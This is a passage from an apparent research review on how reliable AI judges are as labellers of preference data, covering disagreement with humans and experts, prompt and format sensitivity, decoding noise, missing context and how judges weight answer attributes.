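These studies test whether a text has a certain property, whereas a preference label marks which of two answers is better. A researcher can write a rule for what counts as an attack on an opponent, but writing one for what counts as better often means deciding whose preferences should win. Position bias and a judge's preference for its own writing also can't appear when texts are classified one at a time, since both require two answers to compare. The work of Nakamura and colleagues therefore supports using disagreement among models as a sign of ambiguity, but it can't show that judges comparing answers have no further problems.

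A small test on preference data supports both halves of that conclusion. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) used three AI judges to compare corrected versions of ungrammatical sentences. Four people then checked 50 pairs on which the judges were unanimous and 50 on which they split two to one. People reached a consensus more often when the judges were unanimous, as expected if some pairs are ambiguous to both people and judges. The human consensus matched the AI label 77.4% of the time for unanimous judges and 57.9% for split ones. So even when the judges all agreed, they picked a different winner from the human consensus almost a quarter of the time. The percentages imply that people reached a consensus on only 31 of the unanimous pairs and 19 of the split ones, so the exact rates are uncertain.

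### Difficulties that people don't share

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether people and judges find the same cases hard. The study used 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles, which eight people (three experts and five crowd workers) had rated from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Seventeen open-weight models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters then rated the same summaries on the same scale.

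A low rating doesn't make a summary hard to judge, since everyone may agree that it is bad. Cong and colleagues therefore needed to separate difficulty from quality, and they did so with a Rasch model, a tool from educational testing. In its simplest form, it gives the probability that a student answers a test question correctly:

P(correct) = σ( ability − difficulty )

Here σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model. A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. The version for ratings adds further influences, and predicts how likely a rater is to give one score rather than the score just below it:

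log( P(score c + 1) / P(score c) ) = θ − ρ − δ − τ

θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the strictness of the rater, and δ the difficulty of scoring well on the dimension, such as fluency. τ is the height of the step from score c to the next one. Suppose the quality is 1.5, the strictness 0.5, the dimension's difficulty 0.2 and the step from 3 to 4 is 0.3. The right-hand side is 0.5, so a score of 4 is e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely as a 3. For a lenient rater with a strictness of −0.5, a 4 is about 4.5 times as likely.

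Cong and colleagues used these estimates to calculate the rating the model expected for every rater, summary and dimension. The residual is the actual rating minus the expected one. *Residual hardness* is the average size of the residuals, ignoring their sign, for one summary on one dimension. Suppose the model expects ratings of 4.2, 3.8 and 3.4 from three raters. If they give 4, 4 and 3, the residuals are −0.2, 0.2 and −0.4, and hardness is 0.27. If they give 5, 2 and 5, hardness is 1.4. Differences in the raters' strictness can't explain the second set of ratings, so something about this case made the ratings hard to predict.

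The researchers fitted the model separately to the human ratings and the judges' ratings. The two estimates of quality had a moderate correlation of 0.37, but the estimates of hardness had a rank correlation of only 0.09 across the 6,400 combinations of summary and dimension. Whether people found a case hard therefore barely predicts whether the judges did.

The dimensions also differed. Cong and colleagues called a case hard if its residual hardness was above the median for its group of raters.

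| Dimension | Hard for people | Hard for judges |
|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

A plausible reason is that factual consistency requires checking each claim against the article, while coherence leaves more room for personal standards. A model that predicted which consistency ratings were easy for people but hard for judges supported the first part of this explanation. Its most useful features included the number of digits and negations in the summary and the length of the article. However, its predictions were weak, scoring 0.63 when guessing would score 0.5.

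The result held without the smallest judges. When Cong and colleagues compared the three human experts with the seven judges that had at least 7 billion parameters, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the correlation for hardness stayed at 0.09. The gap on factual consistency grew slightly, to 26 percentage points. These judges had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest models, so the study can't show that factual consistency is hard for the judges a leading developer would use.

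Noise may explain part of the low correlation. Each human hardness score is based on eight ratings and each quality estimate on 32, and noisy measurements correlate weakly even when the things they measure are closely related. Averaging hardness over the four dimensions doubled the rank correlation to 0.18, which is still low.

A more basic problem with reading hardness as difficulty is that the model gives each summary a single quality value for all four dimensions. Suppose a summary is well written but contains an invented fact, and every judge gives it 5 for fluency and 2 for consistency. The single value lies somewhere in between, so the consistency ratings have large residuals even though the judges agree and are right. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that hardness can reflect structure the model leaves out. Hardness closely tracked disagreement among people, with correlations between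 −0.83 and −0.87, but tracked disagreement among judges less well, between −0.37 and −0.62. Some cases labelled hard for judges may therefore not have been difficult for them.

Like the political science coding, this study has no preference labels. It uses ratings of single summaries, and a judge may find it easier to see which of two summaries contains a false claim than to score either one alone. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that every hard sample is hard for everyone, because raters can have similar views about quality and still find different samples hard.

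Preference data provide more direct evidence. In Jha's study of expert and crowd labels, one judge labelled 500 samples twice with the same prompt, once giving its verdict in JSON and once as a bare digit. The two sets of labels matched on only 47.2% of samples. The verdict moved from answer A to answer B on 146 samples and the other way on only 3. Ambiguity might make verdicts fragile, but it should move them in both directions. Since the samples were identical in both runs, this one-sided shift came from the judge.

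AI judges can also share a preference that people lack. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared human choices with those of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs of answers, excluding prompts with an objectively correct answer. The models agreed with people about 70% of the time. All three models were more likely to choose an answer that stressed concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, while people were less likely to choose it. Ambiguous pairs alone would not explain why three separate models differed from people in the same direction.

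On Reddit questions about law and academic life, GPT-5.1 agreed with users' votes only about 30% of the time. Ambiguity shared by users and the model can lower agreement only to about 50%, the rate expected by chance. Wedgwood and colleagues found that users favoured shorter and more informal academic advice, while GPT-5.1 favoured longer and more formal advice. Users may vote for wit or familiarity as well as good advice, so the low agreement doesn't prove that the model's advice would be worse.

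Training a judge on human labels is another way to test whether samples are hard for everyone or only for the judge. If the labels conflict too much for anyone to predict, training on more of them won't help. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in AI answers, pooled the votes of eight general-purpose judges. The majority vote matched human labels about 48% and 50% of the time in the two test conditions, with ties as a third option. A much smaller judge, Qwen3 8B, reached 51% and 56% after training on human preferences. The eight judges had therefore missed something predictable, but the gain was modest, so much of the remaining disagreement could still come from real ambiguity.

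### Pairs that divide the judges

Judges also disagree with each other, either because they see different things in the answers or because they value the same things differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these two possibilities. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources and had 21 judges choose the better answer in each pair. The judges also compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, level of detail and factual accuracy, one attribute at a time and with the two answers shown in both orders.

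On 11,524 pairs (23%), at least a third of the judges that named a winner disagreed with the majority. Two judges agreed on the winner of such a pair only 49.8% of the time, but on attributes such as specificity they agreed 84.3% of the time. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans. All 19 found plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found plan A more insightful. They disagreed about whether specificity or insight mattered more.

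This resembles the human-split sample about the wedding speech, where people can agree on what each answer advises and still want different advice. Seven people who rated 23 of the pairs showed a similar pattern. On the 21 pairs chosen because models disagreed, two raters agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on the attributes 92.8% of the time. These are too few pairs to establish how often a sample that divides judges also divides people.

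The high average also hides low agreement on the attributes most relevant to hard-to-verify samples. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but agreed on which had the more correct final answer only 66.0% of the time and on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so many of these disagreements concern facts. Cao and colleagues also counted an attribute only if each judge gave the same verdict with the answers in either order, which removes the comparisons that judges found most confusing.

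To estimate what each judge valued, the researchers predicted its choice of winner from its own verdicts on the attributes:

P(judge prefers A) ≈ σ( b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇ )

Each d records which answer has more of an attribute, each w is the weight of that attribute, and b allows for a general lean towards one answer. Each judge's weights were fairly consistent across different halves of the data, with reliabilities of at least 0.91, but the judges had different priorities, with an average correlation of only 0.61 between two judges' weights.

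Cao and colleagues then kept every judge's verdicts on the attributes and fitted new weights to the reference labels from each source. Some labels came from people and others from AI systems or benchmarks. On pairs not used in the fitting, average agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. One source had style differences that made its labels unusually easy to predict, and without it the gain was 4.0 percentage points. On some of the samples they had labelled wrongly, the judges had noticed the relevant differences between the answers and only weighed them differently from the sources of the labels.

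## The judge's instructions and what it is shown

If a judge detects the right differences between two answers but weights them differently than people do, the easiest fix is to rewrite its prompt. But almost any rewrite changes some labels, and a developer needs to know why they changed before treating the new ones as better.

*Prompt sensitivity* is a change of verdict when the wording changes but the question doesn't. For example, a prompt-sensitive judge might pick A when asked "Which answer is better?" and B when told "Choose the better answer". *Decoding noise* is a change of verdict when the prompt stays the same. A verdict may also change because the new prompt sets different criteria, such as asking for the more accurate answer instead of the more helpful one, and in that case the new verdict may be right.

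Noise can look like an effect of the judge's instructions, as Yorke (2026) found in *Behind Aggregate Scores*. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, and Yorke averaged its verdicts over both answer orders to get a win, loss or tie for each prompt. New instructions that put accuracy first changed 26.9% of these outcomes, but a second run of the original instructions changed 21.2%. After Yorke subtracted the average noise of the two versions, the new criteria accounted for only 6.7 percentage points.

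In three runs of the original instructions, the overall score stayed between 52.8 and 54.0 out of 100 because about as many outcomes moved towards one model as towards the other. Changes that balance out like this have little effect on a comparison of two models, but they make a set of preference labels unreliable because each one changes a label.

### The same prompt, a different verdict

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero a model always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs should match, but Yorke's runs still differed. Hosted models process many requests together, which can slightly change the rounding in their calculations. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that may be enough to change which one the model picks and the reasoning that follows.

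Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each, at the default temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the runs differed from the judge's most common verdict for that pair. This average is misleading because it combines 14 pairs that averaged 2.9% with 15 that averaged 23.6%. Yagubyan grouped the pairs by this rate, so some gap was inevitable, but the unstable group consisted mainly of coding, writing and reasoning tasks. Setting the temperature to zero cut the overall average to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other.

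Yagubyan also randomised the order of the two answers from run to run, so position bias, rather than decoding noise, may have caused some of the changes.

Rewording the judge's prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 tests. Each test used 20 runs per prompt, and if a judge was almost evenly split, another 20 runs of the first prompt could also have changed the majority. To measure prompt sensitivity properly, a study has to repeat the runs of each prompt as well as reword it.

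### What the first RLAIF prompts achieved

In 2023, Lee and colleagues tuned the prompt by trying short and detailed instructions, with and without a request to reason first, and by adding up to eight solved examples. The table shows how often PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human labels with these prompts.

| Instructions | Solved examples | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
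| Short | 0 | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short | 1 | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| Short | 2 | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short, with reasoning | 0 | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 0 | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed | 1 | 76.2% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Detailed | 2 | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed | 8 | 69.8% | – | – |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 0 | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 1 | 77.4% | 67.4% | 69.9% |
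| Detailed, with reasoning | 2 | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

On summaries, agreement with human labels ranged from 69.8% with eight examples to 78.0% with detailed instructions and reasoning. Examples helped only for harmlessness, and only when the judge did not reason first. To check whether they had chosen bad examples for the summaries, Lee and colleagues tried ten different ones, one at a time. The best reached 76.1%, the same as with no example. They suggest that the judge could already interpret the task and that the examples interfered.

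The best prompt beat the short prompt without examples by 1.9 points on summaries, 1.3 on helpfulness and 2.7 on harmlessness. (The paper's text gives the last gain as 1.7, which doesn't match its table.) Even these gains are slightly inflated, because Lee and colleagues picked the best of up to eleven prompts on the same samples they used to score them.

These prompts differ in how much information they give the judge, so the table shows what a developer could gain from prompt design in 2023, but not how much the wording alone matters.

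### Rewording without changing the question

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) built *JudgeSense* to isolate the wording. It has 880 items from datasets with human labels, and each item comes with two instructions that are meant to ask the same thing. One pair asks whether a statement is "factually correct" or whether it is "accurate", with a yes or no answer both times. Every judge gets each instruction twice, which allows two measurements:

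agreement across wordings = share of items with the same verdict under both instructions

agreement with itself = share of items with the same verdict when the instruction is repeated

The result is the judge's consistency across different wordings minus its consistency when the same wording is repeated. Claude Haiku, for example, gave the same rating for a summary's coherence on 79.2% of items across wordings and 99.8% on repetition, so rewording lowered its consistency by 20.6 points. This measure doesn't use the human label, so a judge that rated every item wrongly would still score perfectly if its ratings stayed the same across wordings and repetitions.

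The subtraction can also make a noisy judge look stable. Suppose a judge picks answer A 60% of the time under one wording and 40% of the time under another, so that rewording reverses its usual choice. Two runs of the same wording agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and two runs of different wordings agree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so the measured effect of rewording is just 4 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore ignored any result where the judge agreed with itself on less than 90% of items.

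The researchers tested 25 judges from eight developers, nearly all at temperature zero. Models from one developer may share weaknesses, so the statistical test treated developers, rather than models, as independent. It checked whether the average drop exceeded 2 points, a threshold the researchers set after seeing the first judge's results.

| Task | Judges counted | Average cost of rewording | Clearly above 2 points? |
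|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 points | Yes |
| Say whether a statement is true | 24 | 5.7 points | Yes |
| Choose the better of two answers | 20 | 4.5 points | Not established |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 24 | 3.4 points | Not established |

Ratings were by far the least stable, mostly because a five-point scale leaves more room for small changes. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), instability fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. That was still the highest of the four, but only about 1.3 times the figure for true or false statements.

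The third row, which covers preference labels, shows a modest loss of 4.5 points. Individual judges ranged from no measurable loss to 13.1 points. There are two reasons to expect worse results on hard samples. First, the preference items all had a clear majority among the human voters, which excludes most samples that split human voters. Second, a choice between two options can hide a change in confidence. If a judge's probability for answer A falls from 0.9 to 0.6, its verdict stays the same, but a developer who trains on fractional labels, as Lee and colleagues did, would get quite a different label.

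Nobody has independently checked that the two instructions in each of the 40 pairs mean the same thing, and the benchmark includes no OpenAI models. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version after review and are unusually open about its faults. They had written its 75 items into the code while describing them as drawn from existing benchmarks. The correct answer always came first in the paired tasks, so a judge that always said "A" looked perfect. One instruction had judges say whether a response contained errors, which reversed the meaning of "yes", so a judge that answered both instructions in the pair correctly appeared to contradict itself. This produced nearly the same rate of disagreement in every judge, a sign that the problem was in the test rather than the models.

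The earlier version concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge, but it tested only three models from one developer. Bellibatlu and colleagues retracted the claim after the larger set of models showed that differences between judges were about as large as differences between tasks.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They gave five models an original prompt and four paraphrases on 12 datasets, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers. Agreement was 0.89 with identical prompts but averaged 0.40 across the five wordings, none of which was consistently best. Ten people who worked from the same wordings reached 0.80. The models' agreement across wordings was higher on tasks with a factual standard (0.47 for correctness and 0.69 for whether an answer follows from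 its evidence) than on open-ended answers rated from 1 to 10 (0.28).

Some of the gap between the two studies comes from the measure, since Fleiss' kappa treats a move from 7 to 8 as complete disagreement. The paraphrases were also looser. One prompt asks whether a reply is "understandable" and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", which is arguably a higher standard. Annotators rated the prompts' equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average, so some of what Subasic and colleagues count as prompt sensitivity may come from small changes in the criteria.

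### Where the choice of prompt matters

Changing the prompt can have almost no effect on a model's measured accuracy when the judge has a correct answer to compare with. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the prompt sensitivity reported for language models comes from rigid scoring rules that miss correct answers in unexpected forms. They tested seven models on the same questions with 12 different prompts. On one science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompts under rule-based scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when a judge compared each response with the correct answer instead.

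Hua and colleagues varied the prompts of the models that answered the questions, but did not test rewordings of the judge's prompt. Their result shows that a judge can recognise a known answer in many forms, but a judge that compares two essays has no known answer to check them against.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compares 60 judge designs, which combine ten recent reasoning models with three levels of detail in the prompt and two levels of reasoning effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro first answered 600 very difficult questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. Each judge then saw the question, Gemini's answer and the verified correct answer, and decided whether Gemini was right.

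The designs were 96.5% accurate on average, and all 60 gave the same verdict on 429 of the 600 items. But the choice of design mattered a great deal on the 47 items that Vaugrante and Hagendorff call ambiguous.

| What differed between two designs | Verdicts that differed, all items | Verdicts that differed, ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 4.1% | 36.5% |
| Detail in the prompt | 2.5% | 17.5% |
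| Reasoning effort | 2.0% | 13.5% |

The contrast between the columns is partly circular. An item counted as ambiguous if fewer than 90% of the designs agreed on it, so two designs picked at random must differ on such an item at least 18% of the time. Comparing the rows is more informative. Changing the model changed about twice as many verdicts as changing the prompt did. The effect of reasoning effort was not statistically significant, so a figure of around 13% could be mostly noise, and the prompt's 17.5% isn't far above it. The 96.5% figure is also partly circular, because the researchers treated the designs' own verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of them agreed.

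Two other studies show the same pattern when difficulty is measured by how much people disagreed with each other, rather than with the judge. In the political science texts that Nakamura and colleagues coded, changing the prompt altered a model's label far more often where the human coders had disagreed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had models rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity. People agreed closely on sentiment (alpha 0.86) and less on toxicity (0.68). Changing a single design choice shifted the models' average rating by more than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale in 3% of comparisons for sentiment and 28% for toxicity. Much of the difference came from one scale, which ran from −3 to 3 and led judges to overrate toxicity, probably because zero suggested a neutral sentence.

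Yorke's reruns show the same pattern. Yorke used a separate run to measure how strongly GPT-4.1 favoured one answer. The outcome changed on 43.4% of the prompts where that run had ended in a tie, but on only about 5% of those where GPT-4.1 had strongly preferred one answer. Most samples are easy, so a developer who tests a new judge prompt on a random set will see little change and may conclude that the prompt hardly matters.

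Average accuracy can also hide a change in the kind of mistakes judges make. With the shortest prompt in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, 81.3% of the judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers. With the longest prompt, this share fell to 52.4%, while accuracy hardly changed. The detailed prompt made the judges stricter, so they accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more correct ones.

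### The format of the verdict

The output format can change more labels than a rewording does, though developers often treat it as a matter of convenience. In the clearest case, the judge in Jha's study changed more than half of its labels between a bare digit and JSON, a structured format with brackets and field names. To find the cause, Jha put the opening brackets and field names into the prompt and read the judge's probabilities for the next token. The resulting labels matched the original JSON labels on 94.6% of samples. The text around the verdict had therefore changed it, even though that text contained no information about the answers. Jha tested only one judge in this way, and agreement between formats can't show which of them is closer to human preferences.

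Yorke changed the format more drastically by asking GPT-4.1 for a verdict without any reasoning, which also meant dropping the instructions to draft its own answer and check for errors. This changed 41.6% of the outcomes, 28.2 percentage points more than noise would explain. Only 4.0% of prompts got the opposite winner, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%.

The version without reasoning was also far more consistent, and a second run changed only 5.6% of its outcomes. Developers choosing a judge for its consistency would pick this version, even though it separated the two answers much less often.

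### What the judge can't see

The correct verdict sometimes depends on information that isn't in the judge's prompt. Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant how long she has to return a coat, and one answer says 14 days and the other 30. The right label depends on the shop's policy, so a judge that sees only the question and the answers has to guess. Its input is the same whichever policy the shop has, so it is equally likely to favour 14 days in either case, and rewording the prompt or using a stronger model can't change that.

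Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how such gaps affect accuracy in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. Three judges assessed 1,100 claims, once with the source document and once without it. They were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad items a judge flags and the share of good items it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but using it did nothing to make up for the missing document.

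A large gap is unsurprising here, because the human labels record whether the document supports the claim. Many developers already have a human-written reference answer, which seems a natural substitute for a long source. Kumar and colleagues tested this substitution on news summaries, asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to find sentences that contain errors.

| Shown with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
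|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| A human-written summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| The article | 0.769 | 31% |
| The article and the human-written summary | 0.618 | 70% |

The human summary did not help the judge on its own, and adding it to the article undid most of the article's benefit. Kumar and colleagues think this is because an article has many acceptable summaries, and the judge flagged true sentences that the human summary left out. A reference did help on questions with one correct answer, where balanced accuracy was 0.645 with the question alone, 0.852 with background information and 0.919 with the correct answer. Each result comes from one dataset and one judge, but they suggest that reference answers could make a judge less accurate on the open-ended prompts that make up much preference data.

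In a further test on 166 answers written from retrieved passages, showing the judge the passages raised the share of errors it found by 32 percentage points. Giving it a list of what counts as an error mainly reduced false alarms, by about 3.6 per error-free answer. When shown only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text, but raised slightly more false alarms.

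A judge that lacks the relevant material can make a model's answers worse if the model acts on its verdicts. Kumar and colleagues had two models revise their answers to prompts with strict requirements, such as a word limit, using comments from a judge that saw only the answers. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. When the models were told to revise without comments, the share rose to 87%.

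These experiments test whether a judge finds errors in one text, but a preference label only requires a choice between two. A judge may choose correctly without the source if one answer is obviously careless. The coat example is harder because both answers are equally fluent, as they are in many pairs from specialised work.

### What better prompting can recover

A prompt can supply a missing policy, source or definition, as the revised codebook did for most models in the political science study. These additions are the most valuable changes because they give the judge information it could not have inferred.

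A developer can also reduce noise and prompt sensitivity by combining several verdicts. Subasic and colleagues found that taking the majority verdict across five prompt wordings made judges substantially more stable, but cost five times as much as a single verdict. A cheaper method achieved 86% of the full robustness for about twice the cost of a single verdict. In Yagubyan's study, a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-run verdict. For the least stable pairs, even 50 runs were not enough.

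Both studies measure how well the combined verdict reflects the judge's own usual opinion, which may be wrong. If a judge's verdicts are independent and it picks the human-preferred answer 60% of the time on one sample, a majority vote of 11 verdicts will be right about 75% of the time. On a sample where the judge picks that answer only 40% of the time, the same vote will be right about 25% of the time, so voting makes the label worse. Averaging the verdicts into a fractional label of 0.4 would at least record the judge's uncertainty. But if the judge picks the wrong answer under every wording, the average is as wrong as a single verdict, and nothing in the judge's output shows that a person should check the sample.

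## Task complexity: expertise, many criteria and matters of taste

The type of task might indicate which of a judge's labels are wrong, even when the judge's output doesn't. Xu and colleagues list task complexity among their five causes, but a task can be complex in several ways, and each leads to a different kind of error. A judge may lack the specialist knowledge to spot a mistake. It may identify the same merits as a person but weigh them differently. In a long answer, it may miss some of the many details that should together determine the verdict. And when neither answer contains a mistake, the choice may depend on taste.

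### What specialists notice

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared GPT-4o's and GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to 25 questions in their own field. GPT-4, the AI judge, agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, while the experts agreed with each other 75% and 72% of the time. Telling the judge to act as an expert raised its agreement by 4 percentage points in both fields, or one question in 25.

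The experts and the judge also explained their choices. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the user what condition they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms. The judge often overlooked such dangers, and mostly repeated details from the answers and checked that the answers followed the question. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer. The experts preferred short, plain answers, and one psychologist worried that too much information might alarm a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

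Lay people agreed with the judge 80% of the time in both fields. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that models learn lay preferences in training, much as Jha suggests for crowd workers. A developer who tested the judge only against lay labels would have thought it very good.

A judge newer than GPT-4 also fell short of experts on professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks that took professionals seven hours on average, drawn from 44 occupations. For the 220 released tasks, experts compared unlabelled work by people and models, spending over an hour on each comparison. A grader based on GPT-5 and trained to make the same comparisons agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

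Those percentages give half credit when one side calls a tie and the other picks a winner:

agreement = 1 − | expert's score − grader's score |, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

A grader that called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50%. The actual grader scores 5 points below the experts, which is about a quarter of the experts' margin above 50%. The figures also leave out 12 tasks that the grader couldn't assess reliably, some because it had no internet access.

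The gap is harder to see in medicine because physicians disagree so much with each other. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, physicians decide whether an answer meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians, who split on 22.5% of the cases. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so two of them would agree about 65% of the time by chance, and their agreement corrected for chance (kappa) is only about 0.37. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the benchmark's grader, GPT-4.1.

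*JHealthBench-L* (2026) does find a gap in a smaller comparison, on 52 English cases from the same benchmark. Graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 on balanced F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, while physicians compared with each other scored 0.728.

Replacing a few unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in labels and differences between criteria explained 15.8%, which leaves 81.8% specific to the case. The odds of a split more than doubled when the user had left out context or phrased the question ambiguously, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Even missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. A model that used simple features, such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion,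 scored only 0.58 at predicting which cases would split physicians, where guessing gives 0.5.

A task's field is also a poor guide to its difficulty. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models 200 items from each of five expert-labeled datasets in finance, law and biomedicine. Four models without built-in reasoning matched the experts' labels 64% to 69% of the time on average. They matched 83.5% to 86.5% of labels on one legal dataset but only 43% to 47% on the other. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the average for all four. These were classification tasks, so they test whether a model can apply expert guidelines, not whether it shares experts' preferences.

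### Where judges come closer to experts than lay people do

A judge can do well on specialist work if specialists write down what to look for. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit users who were venting or asking for advice. Working with a clinical psychologist, they defined nine behaviours in three groups. *Soothing* comforts the user, *reframing* offers another way to see the situation, and *endorsing* agrees with the user's account of what happened and who was wrong. Two clinically trained annotators and two judges scored 60 replies, as did about three lay raters per reply.

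Chi and colleagues compared each judge with the average of the two experts. An average is steadier than one person's scores, so these figures look better than they would against a single expert. A fairer standard is how well one more expert would match the average. If any two experts correlate at r, one more expert of the same reliability should correlate with the average of k experts at

r × √( k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) ).

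For soothing, r is 0.80 and k is 2, which gives 0.84. The estimates in the second column are approximate because the study uses weighted kappa, which is similar but not identical to a correlation.

| | Two experts | One more expert against the average (estimate) | Qwen3.8-Max against the average | Claude Sonnet 5 against the average | Lay average against the expert average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
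| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

Both judges came closer to the experts than the lay raters did on soothing, reframing and endorsing. Compared with another expert, they would do worse on soothing, come fairly close on reframing and do better on endorsing. The endorsing result is uncertain because, with only 60 replies, the true agreement between experts could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

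Individual lay raters barely agreed, with reliability of 0.08 for endorsing and below 0.3 for soothing and reframing. Their majority vote caught only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsing that both experts had marked. Lay raters also found friend-style replies about as helpful as therapist-style replies, although the friend-style replies contained more endorsing and less reframing. When a judge's label contradicts a lay preference label on such a sample, it may reflect something that the person missed.

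The judges' task here was easier than ordinary preference labelling because they scored narrow, defined behaviours one at a time. To choose the better reply overall, a judge would also have to decide how to weigh comfort against endorsement.

### Agreeing on the facts and disagreeing on the winner

Suppose a user asks what a loan will cost her over five years. Answer A gives the right total in a dense paragraph. Answer B leaves out a small fee but is much easier to follow. A human and a judge both put A one point ahead on accuracy and B two points ahead on clarity. Each then combines the two:

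preference for A = (weight of accuracy × 1) − (weight of clarity × 2)

| | Weight of accuracy | Weight of clarity | Preference for A | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Judge | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 35% |

The logistic function turns each preference into a probability. The human will probably choose A and the judge will probably choose B, although they agree about both answers. A judge with more knowledge but the same weights would still choose B.

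When one answer is both more accurate and clearer, these two will favour it whatever their weights. They favour different answers only when one answer's lead in clarity is between 1 and 3.3 times the other's lead in accuracy. A judge with the wrong weights can therefore have high average agreement if most samples involve no trade-off.

Cao and colleagues looked at cases where two AI judges could be compared on at least 20 attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases. Priorities can change even between generations of one developer's models. Gemma 3 27B gives more weight to empathy than to correctness, while the newer Gemma 4 31B puts following instructions above correctness. The wordier answer tends to win in some preference datasets and lose in others, so no single set of weights would suit all of them.

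A prompt that lists the criteria leaves the judge to decide how much each one counts. Cao and colleagues compared a prompt of this kind, which named six attributes, with weights for the same attributes that were fitted to reference labels. The fitted weights gave better agreement for three of four judges and nearly identical agreement for the fourth.

Fitting weights also takes few labels. With 256 labels from each of 17 sources, Qwen3.5 9B reached 70.8% agreement with new weights on all 87 attributes, compared with 66.4% after retraining on the same labels. With the full training data, retraining gave higher agreement than new weights for three of the four judges. A developer with a small budget for human labels may therefore do better to fit new weights than to retrain the judge.

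### Long answers

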